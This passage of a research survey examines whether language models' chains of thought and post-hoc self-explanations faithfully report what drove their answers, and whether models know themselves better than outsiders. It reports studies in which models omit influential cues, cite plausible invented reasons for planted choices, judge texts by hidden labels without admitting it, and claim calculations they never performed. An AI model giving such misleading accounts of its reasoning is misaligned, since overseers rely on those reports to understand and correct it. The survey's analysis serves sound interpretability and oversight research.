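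The final response, which comes after the chain of thought, was even less informative. Young searched both texts for words connected with the cue and found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final responses. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and 0%. Young calls this gap suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so a response may have omitted the cue because it was brief.

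All these cues were in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, also delivered cues through software tools, which is how models working as agents get much of their information. The cues revealed the user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative. They checked whether the chain of thought included a decision to tailor the answer to that outlook, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the outlook. For all 15 models, the decision appeared less often when the same text arrived through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also appeared less often when the models had to infer the outlook from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

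This test gives weaker evidence that the cue changed the answer. The cues favoured each side equally often, so a model that ignored them but always took a side would match them about half the time. The observed match rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, but some of the remaining matches may be coincidences.

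*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model may also mention a cue that played no part in its answer, so making models mention cues more often doesn't necessarily make their explanations more faithful.

### Asking the model afterwards

Explanations that models give after answering have often done worse. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), cues such as an expert's opinion raised the rate at which models chose a particular wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the researchers then asked for an explanation, three of the four models credited the cue in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

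In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed three models' answers by inserting text into their chains of thought. They asked the models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a first-person reason for leaving him out at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others were extreme, such as "I hate human". Across 50 such lists, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time without the insertion and between 7% and 44% of the time with it, depending on the model and the type of reason.

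The researchers then asked why the model hadn't mentioned the missing item:

| Model | Gave the planted reason when it was plausible | Gave the planted reason when it was extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise the models offered respectable reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

Anyone who could read the chain of thought would easily spot the planted reason. Some chat software deletes the chain of thought before the next question, which would leave a model little choice but to guess, but the models here seem to have still had access to it. One described the planted instruction and said it was in its private "think" section. If the models could read the chain of thought, their poor results can't be due to the difficulty of detecting their own computation. They disclosed plausible reasons much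 more often than extreme ones, which suggests that they tend to give whichever reason sounds acceptable.

The true rates may be somewhat higher, partly because Hao and colleagues scored strictly. They also report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every planted reason, which seems to include cases where the model had kept the item on the list and so had no omission to explain. When the planted reason was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of cases.

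### Models that grade other texts

Developers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels and asked again. The models had to give a verdict and then a short reason. Because the reasons come after the verdict, they are closer to post-hoc self-explanations, though the paper discusses them as chains of thought.

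GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when it was labelled "2025" and the second "1950", but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini shifted by 16 points. When the labels named the author instead, GPT-4o shifted by 18 points towards factual answers attributed to an "expert" rather than an unknown source, and Gemini shifted by 22 points towards stories attributed to a human rather than a language model. The models' written reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

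Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label. Despite the title, some judges did admit it:

| Judge | Texts | Favoured label | Shift in percentage points | Reasons that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | New over old | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | Human over language model | 45 | 1.5% |
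| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated over uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | New over old | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | New over old | 32 | 57% |

On the factual answers, 58% of Gemma's reasons and 76% of Qwen's also mentioned the author's education. On the stories, both models mentioned dates and education far less often, although the labels still affected their verdicts. They sometimes mentioned a label that had made little difference. For example, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, but swapping those labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gender labels had no consistent effect, and no judge mentioned them.

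The mention rates cover all verdicts, including those that no label had changed. A judge that was swayed in a third of cases and mentioned the label in exactly those cases would score only about 33%, so a low rate can include some accurate explanations. A rate of zero means that the judge never mentioned the label, even when it had changed the verdict. The labels were sometimes relevant. A reader might sensibly prefer a science answer from 2025 to one from 1950, but would then be expected to give the date as a reason. All six judges are older models, and current ones may behave differently.

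### When only the description changes

The cue test checks whether an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether a model's account of its own state stays the same when its situation has not changed. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, they also had to describe their state and rate their strain from 1 to 7.

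The models could also use a second tool, which was described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state but only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. In one run, Opus went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". With a control tool that had a neutral description, ratings fell less in all four models, and Opus's did not fall at all. None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task.

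When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, the ratings fell by about as much as before. Telling the models to ignore such language and rate only progress on the task did not remove the effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4. Given the same instruction, Opus never used the tool.

The models gave these ratings as they worked, so they did not have to reconstruct an earlier state. The task was the same, but the input text had changed, so the models' activations must have changed too. Szeider therefore leaves open two possibilities. The ratings may not describe any internal state, or the tool's description may have altered a state, as a sugar pill can relieve pain, which the models then reported correctly. Either way, a developer would be wrong to read "cautiously optimistic" as a sign that the work was going better.

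### False premises in a user's question

One of Price's examples of taking something for granted is believing someone who tells us that it is still raining. A model does something similar when it answers a user's question containing a false claim as if the claim were true. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge to measure how often models do this. They worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim was true.

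With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across the five wordings, and 37% to 70% at the strongest wording. With reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum, the same models failed to challenge 28% to 55% on average. These figures include neutral replies, so they slightly overstate how often the models agreed. The two strongest wordings also ask for a piece of writing in support of the claim, so the models may have been following instructions without believing the claim.

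Sathyanathan and colleagues read the chains of thought from 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, and found expressions of uncertainty in 57% of them. Those cases don't fit Cook Wilson's description, because the doubt had come up and the model supported the claim anyway. In many of them, the model made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim, then built on those errors in later steps. The other 43% may be closer to taking for granted, but the absence of written doubt is weak evidence that nothing in the model registered an alternative.

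Sathyanathan and colleagues did not ask the models afterwards what they had assumed. The answers would have been hard to interpret, because a model that can see the user's question and its own reply could work out that it had treated the claim as true, as could anyone else who read the conversation. Asking about the claim neutrally in a separate conversation would be more informative. If the model rejected the claim there but supported it when the user presupposed it, the presupposition probably made the difference.

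### Is silence about a cue a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from the cue test. A chain of thought reduces a computation spread across a large network to a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. One that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete without being false, like the apology in the street.

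They first repeated the cue test on three small models, whose chains of thought left out the cue in at least 80% of the cases where it influenced the answer. They then used other methods to examine the chains of thought that left it out.

In one test, the researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain of thought had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. In another test, they retrained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed when it responded without a chain of thought. For one small Llama model, at least half of the chains of thought that didn't mention the cue, and that they could test, contained a step whose removal changed the answer. But when the cue was a data tag naming the answer, replacing the chain of thought with dots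 changed only 1 of 471 answers by a larger Llama model on one set of questions, and none of 188 on another.

Both tests measure whether the text contributed to the answer, but not whether it gives a reader the right idea of why the model chose that answer. An argument built on a made-up fact would pass if it contributed to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought would mention the cue. If *n* responses follow the cue and *c* of them mention it, the chance is

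1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For the professor's opinion, this reached almost 0.9 for one model at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. They take the increase as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the cue even when a particular chain of thought omits it.

This is Zaman and Srivastava's weakest argument, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of responses sampled whenever mentions occur at all. If each chain of thought has a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, but a user who reads only one will still see no mention nine times out of ten. For data tags and for black squares marking the suggested answer, extra responses made little difference in the small models, which by their own reasoning suggests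 genuine unfaithfulness.

The scoring was also error-prone. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect mentions of the cue, and a check against human annotations found that only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. It wrongly flagged a mention in 11% of the explanations that had none. If such errors were independent, it would flag at least one mention in about 85% of batches of 16 explanations that never mention the cue. It can't have made errors at that rate for every cue, because the results for the other cues were flat, but false detections may account for part of the steep rise for the professor. Zaman and Srivastava reran the tests with the dots and the forgotten steps on explanations that contained no words from the cue, and those results held up.

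Their strongest evidence comes from mixing and matching inputs. They took reasoning that the model had written with the cue present but that didn't mention it, and attached it to the original question without the cue. If the model now became more likely to choose C, the cue had worked at least partly through the reasoning. They compared two effects:

direct effect = P(C | cue, original reasoning) − P(C | no cue, original reasoning)

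indirect effect = P(C | no cue, reasoning written with the cue) − P(C | no cue, original reasoning)

Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.1 with neither the cue nor the altered reasoning, 0.3 with only the cue and 0.4 with only the altered reasoning. The cue's direct effect is then 0.2, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.3. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. For the data tag, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect. In the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written with the tag present made the tagged answer less likely.

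These results show that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a cue can still affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as reasoning through which the prompt influences the answer, and many of these chains of thought would meet at least part of that standard. However, they could still badly mislead a reader. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a cue leads the model to take an "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must be kept clear. That misreading may have led to the answer, but the text doesn't mention that the cue caused it. Shoppers who didn't know about the effect of position were in much the same situation.

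Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that leaving out a cue doesn't make a chain of thought false. But readers still can't rely on the chain of thought to learn what an answer depended on. Whether it would help them predict the model's other answers is a separate question.

Their argument is also less convincing for post-hoc self-explanations, which they did not test. A model that leaves Einstein out because of a planted reason, then says it wanted to cover more fields, has named a different cause rather than given an incomplete account of the real one. Similarly, when swapping the labels on two unchanged texts reverses a judge's verdict, the judge explains both choices by the quality of the writing.

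## Does a model's account of itself contain more than an outsider could supply?

Suppose a language model predicts how it will answer 100 new questions, and 70 of the predictions turn out to be right. A second model then studies a sample of the first model's past answers and predicts how the first will answer the same questions. If the second model also gets 70 right, the first model's apparent self-knowledge could all have come from information available to outsiders. If the second gets only 55, the first probably had information that the second lacked.

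The strength of the evidence from a model's 15-point lead depends on the outsider, because a stronger model, or one that had studied ten times as many answers, might have closed the gap. A tie can also mislead if both sides are only guessing, as may have happened in Nisbett and Wilson's observer control.

### What counts as introspection

Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They say a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms, and that state or mechanism helped cause the description. They leave out immediacy, which many philosophers consider a hallmark of human introspection, because it is disputed even in humans.

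Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer, and he correctly says he has a fever. He meets the definition because the fever caused the reading and the reading caused his answer. But anyone in the room could have said the same. In the terms used for the apology in the street, his answer is a reconstruction.

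They propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process doesn't have to be perfect. Because the comparison is based on computation, a model gets no credit for running on better hardware. They set this standard because developers gain nothing by asking the model if an outsider can do equally well with the same computation.

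In *Introspective Interpretability*, the computer scientist Belinda Li also requires privileged access. The outsider in her comparison sees the model's inputs and outputs and has the same budget for training and answering. She also requires that changes in the model cause matching changes in its description of itself. For example, if further training makes a model less inclined to agree with users, its description of itself should reflect that.

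*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats good self-description as a kind of consistency, in which a model's account of its behaviour fits what it does across many inputs. Such consistency is a useful training goal, but it isn't evidence that the model has access to information about itself that an outsider lacks. An outsider's account could fit equally well, and a model could become consistent by changing its behaviour to match what it had said.

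### Guessing one's own temperature

The dispute over these definitions began with a setting called temperature. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the temperature determines how often the software picks an unlikely one. If one token is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is sixteen times as likely at 0.5 and twice as likely at 2. Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. The model appeared to get it right, and they counted this as introspection.

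Song and colleagues repeated the test on four models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They also varied the request, asking for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or one with no style specified, and changing the subject from elephants to unicorns or murlocs (creatures in a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. The models based their reports on the style of the text, which the request had determined.

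In a second study, the same four models also judged the sentences as outsiders. Each saw a sentence and the type of request behind it, and guessed whether the temperature had been high or low. The models judged a sentence they had just written no more accurately than another model's, and did no better than chance in either case.

This is good evidence that these models weren't reporting their temperature, but weaker evidence about privileged access in general, because no model guessed well. The comparison also favored the outsiders, which guessed at a temperature of 0. The models that wrote the sentences guessed at the same temperature they had used for the sentence, and high temperatures make any answer more random.

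Temperature is also an odd thing to ask a network about, because the software applies it after the network has done its calculation, and the network never receives the setting. A model could still have done better than an outsider by detecting that the software kept picking tokens the model had given a low probability. None of the four seems to have done so.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of this kind in which models had an advantage over an outsider. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a particular task) to predict their own responses to a prompt without writing them out. The outsider was a second model that, according to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Binder's team had trained on the first model's behaviour. Each model still predicted its own responses better than the outsider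 did.

The comparison was fair in one respect, because the outsider had been trained on the behavior of the model it was predicting. But the result has limits, some of which Binder and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage often appeared only in simple settings and didn't consistently carry over to different tasks. A model could also have succeeded by working out its response internally and then reporting the relevant feature. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, call this a very limited kind of introspection, because it shows what the model would do but not why.

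It isn't clear that such self-simulation meets Song and colleagues' proposed definition, although they cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged self-access. An outsider who can use the model can ask it the question and read the response. That takes about as much computation as self-simulation and is more reliable, so the model has an advantage only over outsiders who can't run it.

### Explanations that help predict other answers

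A chain of thought or an explanation that leaves out a cue may still help a reader predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations help with such predictions. They gave a model a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms and test results had heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question about another patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.

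Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the explanations remove 6 of its 20 errors per hundred predictions, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. An NSG of 100% means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they made the predictions less accurate.

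Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven existing datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped, with NSGs from 11% to 36.5% depending on the model. By dataset, NSGs ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

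Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted incorrectly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

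Any sensible discussion of heart disease might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These are the average NSGs for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Explanation by a model from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
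| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage may come from hidden reasoning that a model wrote before it answered, but the Gemma models don't write any and still had a small advantage.

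However, the table also shows that the outsiders' explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit, which suggests that most of what made an explanation useful was general reasoning about the case. The remaining benefit is small in practice. If a predictor makes 30 errors per hundred predictions without an explanation, a lead of 4 points in NSG prevents about one more error.

These outsiders also knew very little about the other model. Each was explaining its own answer and had not seen how the other model answered anything else. An outsider that had read a few hundred of the model's answers might have noticed, for instance, that it gives a lot of weight to age. The experiment therefore shows that explanations contain something specific to the model, but not that an outsider couldn't have learned it. The advantage could also come from the model's existing beliefs about heart disease,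 which would influence both its explanation and its later answers even if the explanation didn't describe how it reached the answer being explained.

### An outsider who experiments

An outsider doesn't have to guess. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' explanations with the results of feature attribution, a method that alters parts of the input and records which changes affect the answer most. Three small models answered questions about encyclopedia passages. A predictor, GPT-5 mini, then had to say how each would answer another question about the same passage, with and without help. The gains are in percentage points, and each range covers the three models:

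| What the predictor received | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

A mechanical sentence from an outsider was therefore several times as useful as the model's own after-the-fact account. The outsider had to run the model many times to find that sentence, so the comparison doesn't meet the condition that both sides use equal resources. But a developer who wants to know what a model relied on, and can do the extra runs, would do better to experiment on the model than to ask it.

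The chain of thought beat both, but much of its value wasn't specific to the model. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. Some of this gain may arise because the text reveals the next answer. In one example, the chain of thought includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question is when that office was founded.

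The strong result for sentences also calls for some caution, because rewording the evidence more fluently removed most of the benefit. The reworded version was shorter and may have lost important details, but quoting a sentence from the passage may also have helped the predictor for reasons unrelated to how the model had used that sentence.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Morris and colleagues found that people choosing homes could say quite accurately how heavily they had weighed each feature. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether language models can do the same. They invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat, and they gave him random weights between −100 and 100 for five features such as size and ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training text never included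 the weights.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that each model had learned. They also asked each model how heavily it was weighting each feature, using separate conversations so that it couldn't work out the answer from its choices. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. When the original models, without this training, reported weights for the same characters, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

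The random weights were a good control against guessing, since common sense couldn't have supplied them. But the original models were a poor stand-in for an outsider because they had never seen Macbeth choose anything. An outsider who had seen the choices could calculate the weights from them, as the researchers did. In the study with people, participants did better than observers who had seen every choice, which is a harder test than any the models have passed.

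Training the models on correct reports for half the characters made them more accurate about the other half, raising the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The same kind of training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't given the models, such as which cereal they think Jean Valjean would buy. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. But common sense is useful in these cases, and the researchers compared the trained models with the same models before training, not with an outsider's guesses.

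Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose large flats for Macbeth might also train it to state that Macbeth likes large flats, even if the statement doesn't draw on any information about how the model chooses. The statement would be accurate, and an outsider without the training data couldn't match it, but it wouldn't be a report of the decision.

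### Training models to describe their own workings

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave the outsiders much more information. They fine-tuned several models on the same training examples to describe what happens inside one target model, Llama-3.1-8B. The main task was to describe the kind of text that activates a given direction in the target's activations. If a direction responds to "Tokyo", "Paris" and "NYC", a good description is "city names". Each fine-tuned model received the direction itself as part of its input.

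They scored a description by using it to predict how strongly the direction would respond to various texts, and then correlating the predictions with the real responses. A perfect score is 100. These are the results for whole activations, a kind of input that the explainers had not met in this training:

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 49.3 |
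| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the target with extra training) | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (much larger), with better translation | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (a different family) | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with basic translation | 12.6 |

The copy of the target did far better than a model about nine times its size. It also learned faster. With 0.8% of the data, it reached 71% of its final performance on the directions used in training, while Qwen reached 35%.

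But the table suggests that the advantage comes from similarity to the target rather than exclusive knowledge. All the explainers received the activation, and the ones most like the target could use it most easily. The earlier version of Llama did as well as the target's own copy. The large model needed an added component to translate the target's activations into a form it could use, and its score more than doubled when the researchers trained that component in advance. The target's advantage over most outsiders still meets Li's definition, since they got equal training.

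In another task, the explainers predicted how a model's answer would change if an activation from a different input replaced part of the original computation. Predictions about Qwen were right 64.0% of the time when Qwen made them and 54.1% when Llama did. Predictions about Llama were right 48.6% of the time when Llama made them and 41.7% when Qwen did.

The advantage did not hold in the task closest to the cue test, where the explainers had to say whether removing a hint such as "Hint: A" would change an answer, and to what. Qwen was right about Llama 33.1% of the time, while Llama was right about itself only 18.2% of the time. Li and colleagues still see a form of privileged access here, because each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. But for predicting Llama's answers, Qwen's skill at the task mattered more than any access Llama had to itself.

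### Keeping up with a changing self

In those experiments, the target model stayed fixed while a copy of it learned to describe it. A model that learns to explain itself may change in the process, and its explanations may then fit only its earlier behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem and found a more encouraging result.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer would change without a cue. The cue was a hint in an exam question, a first-person or third-person framing of a moral dispute, or a description of the user's role in a request that the model might refuse. The explanations treated as correct during training were based on the original model's behaviour and never changed. The researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original answers, but it still drifted somewhat. When its old and new behaviour called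 for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for disputes and 63% for refusals.

A model that had simply memorised its training examples would have matched the old behaviour, as happened without the penalty for drifting. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training examples have to agree well enough with what the model currently does. When they deliberately made some of the examples wrong, the effect held when at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. But it also held when all the explanations came from a Llama model and agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, so the amount of agreement can't be all that matters.

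The researchers also taught the model answers, without explanations, to nonsense questions about made-up things. It then explained its behaviour on those questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A version that hadn't learned the nonsense answers explained that behaviour correctly only as often as chance would predict.

These explanations clearly depend on the model's present behaviour, which is a stronger result than a match with fixed examples. But the model might produce them by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer without the hint and then stating that answer. Consistent with this, copying activations from one run to another tended to shift the answer and the explanation in the same direction. An outsider who can delete the hint and ask again would get the same information directly. Each model also learned only one task of this kind, so the result doesn't show whether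 a model could explain an influence that nobody had pointed out to it.

### Knowing whether one will be right

People sometimes know that they know something before they can recall it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations contain similar information about whether its answer will be correct. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activations on reading the question. They didn't ask the models anything. For the observer control, they trained other probes to predict whether the first model would answer correctly from a different model's activations on the same question.

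On ordinary sets of questions, the outsiders did about as well in most comparisons. Ashuach and colleagues noticed that this could hide a real difference, because their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outsider whose activations showed only whether it would succeed could therefore predict the other model's success about 80% of the time, with no information about that model.

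They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted better than an outsider's. In mathematics they had no advantage, and on one set of school problems the outsiders did better. A plausible reason is that an outsider can judge how hard a calculation is, but whether a model has retained a particular fact depends on that model. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits this explanation.

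The advantage was small on the score Ashuach and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a larger outsider added to the comparison, the three main models led by 0.015 to 0.034 on factual questions, averaged over layers. The paper's figures imply that even the models' own activations averaged only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Selecting cases where the two models differ also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because an outsider's sense of its own success is then always the wrong guide to the other model's success. That makes the small lead on facts less impressive and the lack of a lead in mathematics more convincing.

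A probe's success also doesn't show that the model can report what the probe detects, because information in the activations may not affect the model's answer when somebody asks how confident it is.

### Is the control group missing?

In 2026, critics complained that research on introspection in language models had dropped the control that made Nisbett and Wilson's result persuasive. They said researchers checked models' accounts against the facts but never asked how well a stranger would have done.

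Binder and colleagues included an outsider for comparison in 2024, and so did Song and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Mayne and colleagues, and Ashuach and colleagues. The criticism that studies lack this comparison is therefore wrong about the field as a whole. The critics were mostly looking at a different kind of experiment, in which researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and ask whether the model detects anything.

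The complaint is more useful as a criticism of how little information some outsiders received. Those who explained medical answers hadn't seen the model's other answers, and those who guessed Macbeth's tastes hadn't seen his choices. The critics propose a harder test, in which a model predicts what it will do in later sessions and outsiders see more of its past record than the model can. None of the studies above includes this test, which would show whether a model still predicts its own behavior better than someone who knows it well.

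It may be harder for a model's account of itself to improve on an experiment than on a well-informed outsider's explanation. If researchers can rerun the model with one thing changed, they can usually find out what an answer depended on, and the model's account can at best save them the work. The account would be most valuable when nobody can repeat the situation, for example after an agent has sent an email or deleted a file and the record of the information it had is incomplete. Researchers can't easily check an account in such a case, so they would have to trust it because the model had done better than outsiders in cases they could check.

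## Does an explanation reuse the computation that produced the answer?

Suppose a model answers B because a note in the question says an expert chose B, and then gives reasons that don't mention the expert. The note may have had no effect on those reasons, and the model may have built them from the question and the answer alone. Or the note may have shaped them, perhaps by drawing the model towards points an expert might raise. Arshia Eftekharizadeh argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that the text would look the same either way.

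An explanation that does mention the note is also hard to classify, because the model can read the note again when it gives its reasons. To find out whether an explanation draws on the computation behind the answer, researchers therefore have to examine the model's activations, or change them and see how the explanation is affected.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. But when they traced the computation, they found that one path through the network estimated the sum roughly, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. For example, if the rough estimate were "between 88 and 97" and the last digit 5, only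 95 would fit.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it. If so, its explanation was a reconstruction that anyone taught arithmetic at school could have given without knowing anything about the network. The model may also have taken the question as a request for a way to add the numbers rather than a description of its own processing.

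In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace a model's computation using a more readable substitute they trained for part of the network. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers follow which features activate which others, then test the result by changing those features in the original model. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas on the path between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

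The method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers have tried, and even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. So Haiku could conceivably also do something like carrying in a part of the network they didn't trace. But other models don't seem to add in the schoolbook way either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating these points, much as we add hours by turning the hand of a clock.

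Anthropic's researchers also compared Claude's written reasoning with its computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, they found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. Claude's written steps can therefore match its computation on some problems but not others, and a reader who sees only the text may not be able to tell when they do.

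### A cause that the researcher planted

Tracing a computation by hand takes hours, even for a short prompt. Eftekharizadeh instead planted a known cause and tested whether the computation that produces the explanation depends on it.

The cue was a sentence stating that an expert had concluded that the answer was X, an option that was always wrong. It raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models but rarely appeared in the explanations. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the rise was only about 30 points. To get an explanation, Eftekharizadeh had each model complete the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because".

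Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often than the other models did, but mostly when it had not followed the expert's advice. Eftekharizadeh wrote the answer X into every prompt so that changes inside the network could affect only the explanation, which meant that models sometimes had to justify an answer they hadn't chosen. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those cases, compared with 3.1% of cases where it had followed the expert.

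Eftekharizadeh also prepared a version of each question in which the expert named a different wrong option, X′. If the model uses the expert's opinion to produce its explanation, then changing the network's internal record of that opinion from X to X′ should shift the explanation towards what the model would have written if the expert had named X′.

Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a model uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh points out that each could arise for an unrelated reason, and pairs each with a control to rule that reason out:

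| Evidence | Favourable finding | Unrelated reason | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
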